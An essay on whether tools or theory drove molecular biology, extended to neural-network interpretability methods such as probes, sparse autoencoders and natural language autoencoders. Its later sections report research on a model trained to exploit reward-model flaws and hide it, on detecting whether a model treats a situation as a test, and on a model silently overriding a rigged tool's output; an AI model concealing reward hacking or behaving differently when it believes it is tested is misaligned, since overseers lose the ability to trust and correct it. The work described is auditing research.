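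Lists of major discoveries also leave out most of the mistakes, such as the mesosome and Svedberg's law of subunits. This partly explains why, according to *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, scientists have since abandoned only 1 per cent of more than 750 major discoveries.

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald published every decision behind his own count, which makes it easier to check. *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012) sorts the science Nobels of 1991 to 2011 into 63 for method and 14 for theory. In physiology or medicine, the split was 21 to 2. But "method" includes most experimental findings, such as Jens Skou's discovery of the enzyme that pumps sodium and potassium through cell membranes, which won half of a chemistry prize. The other half counts as theory, although one of its winners, John Walker, had used X-rays to work out the structure of an enzyme.

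Greenwald also recorded whether the winners had created the method themselves. In physiology or medicine, the category nearest to molecular biology, more than half of the "method" awards relied on methods that already existed. Greenwald classes 82 per cent of awards overall as "method" awards, while Krauss classes 28 per cent of Nobel discoveries as methods. The two cover different years, but most of the gap must come from their different definitions of a method.

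*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) tries to record when scientists first observed something and when they understood it, and has a similar problem. For one prize in nuclear physics, the paper records the theory as coming first because the Nobel committee had not rewarded the observations that prompted the theory.

A count of ordinary papers avoids the bias towards famous successes. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, applied a text classifier to more than 3 million articles and found that the share of articles mainly offering new methods rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. This is good evidence about what scientists now publish, but it provides little evidence about what causes discoveries, and the data start after the main events in molecular biology.

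So the counts add little to the case histories. They make it very plausible that major discoveries usually involve some special technique, which few people would deny, but they cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the technique.

### How much of it was physics

Olby considers X-ray crystallography the most important contribution from physics, and even that was a hybrid of physics and crystallography. He thinks biological techniques, such as the methods of genetics, the transfer of genes between bacteria, and the plaque count, mattered just as much.

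The plaque count measures how many phages a liquid contains. A biologist dilutes the liquid, say ten-million-fold, and spreads a tenth of a millilitre on a plate covered with bacteria. Each phage infects a bacterium, its offspring infect the neighbours, and after some hours there is a clear spot, or plaque, where the bacteria have died. If the plate has 50 plaques, the original liquid contained

50 × 10 × 10⁷ = 5 billion phages per millilitre

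The method also has a theoretical basis. Halving the concentration of phage halves the number of plaques, which shows that a single phage is enough to start a plaque. If two phages were needed, the number would fall to about a quarter. The procedure needs a dish, a pipette and a warm cupboard, and much of the work of Delbrück's school depended on it.

Biologists used gene transfer to answer questions that no picture of a molecule could settle. In the late 1950s Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod wanted to know how bacteria switch off the gene for an enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. They mated bacteria so that the gene for the enzyme and a working regulator gene entered cells that lacked both. The cells began making the enzyme at once, but later stopped unless they had a substance resembling the sugar. This suggested that the regulator gene produces something that switches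 off the enzyme gene, and that this product takes time to build up.

Biochemists contributed enzymology, chromatography and methods for finding the order of amino acids, and they felt that molecular biologists gave them too little credit. One called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence". The dispute was also about money. In 1968 a working party under Kendrew asked the British government for centres of excellence in molecular biology, and described the field as based largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics, without mentioning biology. The Biochemical Society set up a committee under Hans Krebs, which welcomed the prospect of funds but considered the subject very much a part of biochemistry.

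Kendrew had already argued about the field's origins with Gunther Stent, a member of Delbrück's phage group who considered that group the main source. In *How molecular biology started* (Scientific American, 1967), Kendrew replied that the field had two sources, American research on how phages pass on information and British research on the structure of large molecules. On this account the double helix brought the two together, since Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the structural one. Olby finds this neat but too narrow, because it leaves out the people who worked on plant viruses, on the chemistry of dividing cells and on proteins.

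Physicists led both groups in the dispute, but only the British group relied mainly on an instrument from physics. Harold Varmus similarly notes in Physics World's *The impact of physics on biology and medicine* that Delbrück and Luria counted virus infections by hand and eye, like any other biologists. He rejects hospital physicist Sergei Feitelberg's 1967 complaint that the physicist's role in medicine was that of "a glorified technician". Varmus thinks physicists also brought a quantitative way of attacking problems.

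Some historians put more weight on status. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that physicists treated biology as territory to conquer and used their instruments as a source of power, and that the real successes came from biological thinking. Olby accepts that status played a part but is not convinced that the people with the instruments lacked biological ideas. Bernal's and Astbury's work supports him, since both chose their specimens for what proteins do in living things.

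Some of the projects that Weaver funded also count against the idea that physics conquered biology. In the Netherlands, the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver worked together on photosynthesis and other effects of light, and neither took charge. Kluyver told a Rockefeller officer that Ornstein's constant checking of his light sources had opened his eyes. A similar project in Chicago had difficulty during periods without a biologist.

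In *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, which she subtitled a history of "cognitive and political synergy", Keller (1990) stresses the authority that physics lent to the new field. This seems to fit the 1968 report, which was a request for money and put physics first. Such authority is a different kind of contribution from a tool or a theory, and it may have affected who got grants and posts more than any result.

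Overall, the claim overstates the role of physics. Physicists supplied X-ray diffraction and the cyclotrons and reactors that made isotopes, and physicists and engineers both contributed to the electron microscope. The ultracentrifuge came from physical chemistry, so it counts only if that field is considered part of physics. Sequencing, the plaque count, bacterial genetics and the cell-free extracts that revealed the genetic code came from outside physics.

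### Good measurements and the wrong gene

Some of the evidence about DNA from before 1944 was very good, but biologists who believed that genes were protein found ways to explain it away. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tools matter more than theory.

In 1941 Alexander Hollaender and Chester Emmons reported how mutations in fungi depend on the wavelength of ultraviolet light. The most effective wavelengths were around 2,600 Å, which nucleic acid absorbs strongly, rather than around 2,800 Å, where most proteins have an absorption peak. The obvious conclusion is that the gene contains nucleic acid, but Hollaender and Emmons warned against overemphasising it because they thought the nucleic acid might only absorb the energy and pass it to the attached protein.

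Torbjörn Caspersson and Jean Brachet found that DNA is in the nucleus and that RNA is plentiful in the surrounding cytoplasm, where cells make most of their protein. They too interpreted this on the assumption that genes are made of protein. Once biologists accepted that genes are DNA, the same observations suggested that information passes from DNA to RNA and from RNA to protein. If genes are DNA, an ordinary body cell, with two sets of chromosomes, should contain twice as much DNA as a sperm cell, with one. Biochemists had already confirmed this prediction in 1948.

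Hollaender and Emmons's ultraviolet measurement was already good enough, so better lamps would not have helped them. They lacked a reason to doubt that genes were made of protein. Avery supplied one with bacteria and chemistry, and Chargaff supplied another with chromatography. The change of theory therefore depended on techniques, but mostly not on techniques from physics.

Molecular biology also kept some general theories. In a 1957 lecture, Crick proposed that the order of the bases in a nucleic acid is all that determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. He added what he called the central dogma, that once information has passed into protein it cannot get out again. Crick's scheme implied that mutations along a gene should change amino acids in the same order along the protein, and geneticists found in the 1960s that they do. In 1970 the discovery of an enzyme that copies RNA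 into DNA astonished many biologists, who thought the central dogma ruled it out, although Crick's version did not.

This theory of the subject came from someone trained as a physicist, and biologists still use it, but its content is genetics and chemistry. Bohr and Schrödinger hoped for new principles or laws, but nothing comparable came of those hopes. It is therefore fair to say that biology kept the tools of physics and not its theories of life, but wrong to say more broadly that tools built the field and theory did not.

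### What would have happened without them

Another way to judge a contribution is to ask how soon someone would have got the same result without it. Nobody can be sure of the answer, but independent discoveries help us estimate it.

Isotope labels seem the hardest to replace. Schoenheimer could hardly have got his results without them, and Nirenberg and Matthaei needed carbon-14 to detect the tiny amounts of protein their extracts made. Hershey and Chase's result depended less on labels, since other researchers showed later in the 1950s that the nucleic acid of a plant virus can cause an infection without the virus's protein.

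X-ray crystallography was just as necessary for proteins, since no other method produced the atomic structure of a protein until the 1980s. It is less clear how necessary X-rays were for the work on DNA. Without them, there would have been no pitch or spacing to build a model from, nor the exact bond lengths that Pauling and Watson and Crick used. But Nirenberg's experiment did not depend on knowing the shape of DNA, so much of the genetic code might have been worked out at about the same time anyway.

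The ultracentrifuge seems replaceable as a tool for weighing molecules. In 1925 Gilbert Adair found about the same weight for haemoglobin as Svedberg did by measuring osmotic pressure, the pressure that builds up when water flows through a membrane into a solution. The centrifuge was harder to replace as a tool for separation, since biochemists used it to isolate ribosomes and to sort the contents of liver cells. No other method could match electron microscopy for showing the fine structure of cells, although the study of genes needed it much less. Two groups had working sequencing methods in the same year, so losing either would have caused little delay.

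The same test applies to theories. Without Watson and Crick's copying scheme, Meselson and Stahl would have had little reason to look for a hybrid band. The other theories by physicists that turned out to be right seem easier to replace. Hoagland and Zamecnik found transfer RNA without having heard of Crick's adaptors. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg gave a second, simpler proof of Luria and Delbrück's conclusion about mutation. They pressed velvet onto a plate of bacterial colonies and used it to print the same pattern on several plates containing phage. Resistant colonies came up in the same places on each copy, so the mutants had been on the original plate before they were exposed to phage.

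## Instruments for looking inside neural networks

Researchers can copy a neural network's activations exactly, so mistakes arise mainly in the next step, when they try to calculate something a person can understand from millions of numbers. These calculations rely on assumptions about how a network stores information, and since 2025 several groups have checked them with negative controls. Some scores that researchers had taken as signs that a tool worked were nearly as high on networks that had learned nothing.

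Most of the tools are for language models, the networks behind chatbots. These read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. Researchers picture this list as an arrow in a space with 2,304 dimensions and look for directions that stand for concepts. Looking at one entry at a time is not enough because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*.

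### Probes and interventions

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations show that a text is in French. She collects activations from texts that she has labelled French or not French, and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for French and close to 0 for everything else. Here h is the activation, and w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding up the results. Given a new activation, the probe returns a probability.

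A probe takes little compute, but it can detect only properties that researchers thought to look for and could label. It can also detect information that the network never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give the example of language models that encode grammatical properties they do not need for their task, and compare this with human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will classify the object.

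Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations. They can set a component's activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching), or add a multiple of a chosen direction to them (steering). For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

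The result of patching depends on which replacement the researcher chooses and how she measures the effect. In ablation, later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing one, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect doesn't show that the component was unimportant. A large effect can mislead too. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions.

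### Three features in two dimensions

Language models seem to handle far more concepts than they have dimensions. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores many features as overlapping directions and relies on few of them being active at once.

The smallest example has three features and two dimensions. The features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. Measuring a feature means multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products.

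| Active features | Activation | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, a researcher can ignore the negative readings and recover it exactly. When two are active, she recovers the right two at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel and she detects none of them.

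A worse ambiguity arises because the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give exactly the same activation as strengths of 2, 1 and 1. Measuring the activation cannot distinguish them, much as many arrangements of atoms would leave the same marks on a crystallographer's film. The researcher has to assume that the network uses as few features as possible. This sparsity assumption is a claim about networks, so part of a theory of networks is built into the instrument, whereas Bragg's law assumes nothing comparable about proteins.

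Interference matters less in a larger space. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the example. A hundred other active features of strength 1 would disturb a reading by about √100 × 0.02, or 0.2. A network could store a great many features this way, as long as few are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

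A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without any labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, often 32 times as many as there are dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

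z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of the table of weights W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the total feature strength, and it pushes most strengths to zero.

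In the two-dimensional example, with λ at 0.1, strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce the activation with a penalty of 0.1, while 2, 1 and 1 have a penalty of 0.4, so training favours the simpler description. But the penalty also produces artefacts. The loss for a single active feature is lowest at a strength of 0.95, so readings are slightly too low. The penalty can also create false features. Features 1 and 2 add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing at 60 degrees. If they often occur together, an extra dictionary entry in that direction would reduce the penalty for the pair from 0.2 to about 0.1, so training favours adding it even though the network has no such feature. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

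The features come without names, so researchers collect the texts that activate each one most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They test the description by checking whether a model can use it to predict which other texts activate the feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI researchers that a description can pass such a test because it describes something merely correlated with what the feature does.

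An attribution graph estimates which features led to a particular answer. It uses gradients, which measure how much the answer's score would change if a feature became slightly stronger. If a feature has a strength of 3 and each small increase raises the score by twice as much, its estimated contribution is 6. Arrows show the main contributions between features, giving a diagram of the steps. The diagram can include only features in the dictionary, and a gradient may poorly predict what would happen if a feature were removed entirely.

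*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used such a graph to study a puzzling response from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was processing the question, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

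### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

In "Einstein from noise", averaging produced a portrait from images that contained none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a comparable check on sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models, which range in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In a second version, they kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each input token and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the weights from before training.

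They trained autoencoders on each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model described the features, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated the features. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared. The control scored close to chance, so the procedure does not produce high scores for every input. A random network still preserves structure from its input, because the same word always enters it as the same numbers. An autoencoder can then find an easily described feature for that word.

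The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and randomised networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomised ones they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has learned anything from a trained network, not that autoencoders learn nothing from one. Earlier tests on one-layer language models and on models trained on chess had distinguished trained from random networks quite well, and in the Pythia family, too, the gap was wider for small models.

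Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random, and in another they fixed the encoder. In the loosest version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.) The headline results were close:

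| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the autoencoders look worse than they are. The 0.79 comes from the loosest version. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space where chance similarity is about 0.02. With the directions or the encoder completely fixed, the share of variance fell to about 0.6, and the score for changing facts fell to roughly the same level.

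Concept detection is the exception. In one comparison, autoencoders with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some feature by chance. Svedberg's law of protein weights was too easy to satisfy in much the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Real activations have more dimensions and so less interference, but they also have correlations that this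 test left out. The researchers present all these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Do two autoencoders agree, and do they beat a probe?

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights. If the features are really in the network, starting from different random weights should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual procedure for identifying shared features. The procedure pairs the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counts a pair as shared only if the encoder and the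 decoder give the same pairing, with similarities above 0.7 in both.

TopK autoencoders were less consistent than the older kind with a penalty, although TopK recovered known features best in the artificial test. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of what the network "truly" uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly defends the method by showing that features that fail to reappear individually still cover the same region of the space together, much as two surveyors can lay different grids over the same field. This makes it less likely that the unstable features are noise, but it does not justify their labels, which are what most people wanted from the method.

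Another way to judge a complicated instrument is to compare it with a simple one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They used probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did much worse. A probe using about 20 features learned the training examples well enough but was distinctly less accurate on the unfamiliar requests.

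Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested autoencoders under conditions that might favour them, such as very few examples, unequal groups, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual data sets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests use a task that probes do best. Researchers with enough labelled examples of harmful requests don't need a dictionary of features. An autoencoder is supposed to help when researchers don't yet know what to look for. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the method harder to test, because it is hard to count the discoveries a tool should have made. The method is still being developed, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

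### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the dictionary with ordinary English. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a very similar method. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. With h for the activation and ĥ for the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

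‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions and becomes more likely to produce the kind that led to a small error.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model produces nonsense, because the model was never trained on activations in place of words. So the researchers first used another Claude model to generate guesses, from the text alone, about what a language model might be processing at a given point, and trained both copies on those guesses. The reconstructions then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

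The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited descriptions to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", although only about half the attempts produced a clean alternative. In another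 experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a rule that rewarded even numbers. The model gave more odd numbers, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

The descriptions often contain false statements. In those from the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirm anything important by another method. This approach worked when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to search the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English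 but whose answers were still in the original language.

### Testing the descriptions

In Anthropic's main practical test, an AI agent investigated a model with odd habits and succeeded if it found their common cause. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of the flaws was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

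According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned the invented documents and may have drawn some of the answer from its own weights rather than from the activation. Results also depended on the choice of layer, as verbalizers for a later layer never mentioned the scoring programs.

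The researchers also used the method to check whether a model's activations mark a situation as a test when its written reasoning does not mention one. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as positive if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The positive rate was 16 per cent in a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent on a standard programming benchmark, but less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. As a further control, they tried 50 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. Two were positive, and both were about designing evaluations.

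The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses would count as positive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In all eleven evaluations they tried, rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as expected.

In the most worrying control, reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers outside Anthropic trained the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but told Claude to make its initial guesses false.

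| Initial guesses | Variance reconstructed | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 per cent | 21 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| Deliberately false | 68 per cent | 0.08 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Reconstructions from a verbalizer that was almost always wrong were nearly as good as those from a normal one. One reason may be that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 67 per cent. In a milder test, the researchers had Claude add a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training quickly removed the sentence, since it took up space and carried no information. False statements that varied with the text could still carry information, so training put little pressure on the verbalizer to drop them.

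The experiment used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own recipe for that model, and the descriptions from Opus 4.6 are much more accurate. But the Opus system also reconstructs less of the variance, 61 per cent, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. This suggests that a description can identify an activation reliably without describing it well.

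Another objection is that a verbalizer may only reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it. Researchers have tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the word in descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of positions across twelve such models, using verbalizers that were not trained on the modified models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the modified model's and recovered the word for most of their models. These results are good evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text, though a verbalizer that only reconstructs the text might also guess the word from the hints.

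Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

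They also found that training can go on too long. Every score improved during the first 100 rounds, but by round 500 the descriptions had become less informative about mathematical reasoning and historical period, even though the reconstructions were still improving. Rewarding true statements in a short final stage of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague statements are seldom false.

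### Susceptibilities, a measurement from physics

One group of researchers has borrowed a measurement directly from statistical physics. A susceptibility is the response of a system to a small push, such as the change in a magnet's magnetisation M when somebody applies a weak field. Physicists can calculate it without applying any field, from how much M fluctuates by itself at temperature T. In suitable units,

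χ = Var(M) / kT

For a neural network, the push is a slight change in the mixture of training text, and the response is a change in one component of the network. Retraining the network for every possible change would take far too long. Researchers instead let the component's weights wander at random around their trained values and record how the network's errors fluctuate. For one component and one token, the susceptibility is

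χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the network's average error as the component's weights wander, ℓ is the error on that token, L is the average error on all tokens, and Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If disturbing the component hurts the prediction of a token more than it hurts predictions in general, χ is negative, and the component probably helps with that token.

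*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied this to a model with only 3 million weights as it learned. Earlier work had divided the model's training into stages, in which it first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer combinations, and later formed components that continue a sequence it has seen before. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for many tokens and used a program to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a flat map. As training went on, the map developed a long body with distinct parts, including a "spacing fin" of tokens involved in counting spaces, which nobody had known to look for.

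Both steps could produce artefacts. Each susceptibility has a sampling error because it came from only four random walks of 100 steps. It also depends on how tightly the researchers hold the weights near their trained values. Flattening many dimensions into two distorts distances and can make groups look more separate than they are. *Patterning* (2026) provides some reassurance by describing a change to the training data that was meant to stunt the spacing fin. The susceptibilities for spacing changed most, as intended, but those for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words also shifted somewhat.

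Physics supplies only a theory of the instrument here. The formula calculates any network's response from fluctuations, but doesn't predict what a language model will learn.

### Sharing the equipment

Copying activations requires running the model, and large models need hardware that few universities own. Training a natural language autoencoder takes even more computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, the main stage of training ran for a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

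The National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University with US National Science Foundation funding, runs large open models on shared machines. Researchers send it a short program that specifies which activations to copy or change, and get back the results. This is a little like how Rochester's physicists shared their cyclotron in 1938. Neuronpedia, a public website, similarly hosts ready-made tools. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the site would offer Anthropic's new autoencoders for open models.

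Anthropic also released its training code, which let outside researchers test what happens when the initial guesses are false. They had to use Qwen because Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the models Anthropic audits.

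## The argument from molecular biology for tools or theory in interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether better tools will be enough to explain neural networks or whether researchers first need a theory of what to look for. People on both sides have cited the history of molecular biology, but both versions of that history leave out a good deal. Neural networks also differ from genes and proteins in ways that affect the argument.

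### Bau's argument and a reply

At a machine learning workshop, David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, argued for experiment. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, repeated the argument in an online discussion. According to this argument, many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to solve the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine and reasoned that hereditary information must be digital so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. Then Franklin, Watson and Crick used X-ray data to find the structure of DNA, which explained far more, and nearly all progress in biochemistry since then has been empirical. Interpretability might also advance mostly through experiment.

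Von Neumann's theory correctly anticipated how cells use DNA. In the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, he described a machine that reproduces by using a tape of instructions twice. It follows the instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, to make proteins and to pass on to their offspring. Von Neumann's machine existed only on paper, in a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. Biologists could not use his theory to work out which molecule was the tape, and it seems to have had little influence on the people who identified it.

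Bau also gives X-rays too much credit. The photographs gave Watson and Crick the dimensions of the molecule, but the base pairs came from chemistry. Some of the progress after 1953 was theoretical, too. Crick predicted the adaptors, and Jacob and Monod produced a theory of how bacteria switch genes on and off.

A forum reader who had studied neuroscience up to graduate level made a different objection, that data are of little use without a theory of which data matter. Neuroscientists have measured the brain in finer and finer detail for a century, and many of them agree that they still barely understand it. The reader had once tried to find out whether all parts of the human cortex run the same basic algorithm. A huge number of papers described the structure of the cortex, but almost none helped, because nobody knew how structure relates to function. If one type of neuron is denser at the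 front of the brain than at the back, for example, that difference might or might not matter.

The reader also cited Schrödinger's "aperiodic crystal" as a theory from which Watson and Crick learned where to look, and suspected it had sped up the search at a time when many biologists thought genes were protein. Kwa accepted that this kind of guidance mattered, but he probably conceded too much, because the phrase fits a protein as well as it fits DNA. The evidence pointing to DNA came from Avery's and Chargaff's experiments.

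The neuroscience example is harder to answer, but it does not clearly favour theory. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The diagram does not let anyone predict what the worm will do. That may be because biologists lack a theory, or because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers who study artificial networks know both for every connection. Kwa argued from this that interpretability already has the equivalent of the brain scanner that neuroscientists want, and lacks only the software.

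Kwa and the reader also disagreed about how hard it is to find a theory once the data exist. Kwa had suggested that anyone could have discovered relativity easily with enough observations, such as the drift of clocks on satellites. The reader answered that new concepts take serious work even with the data. Darwin needed more than a year to get from the idea that breeders select animals to the idea that nature does. Kwa partly conceded the point about relativity. He had thought the hard part was finding the equations that relate measurements made by moving observers, but Hendrik Lorentz worked those out between 1892 and 1904, and it still took Einstein to explain them in 1905.

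Finally, the reader argued that biology is less of a success than Bau implied. Biologists cannot cure cancer or ageing, define life, or explain why a person's two arms grow to about the same length, and the reader blamed a lack of theory. Kwa disagreed about cancer. He expected a cure to come from experiment and engineering rather than a unified theory, because biologists already know that cancer has many mechanisms, including dozens of cancer-causing genes of about seven types.

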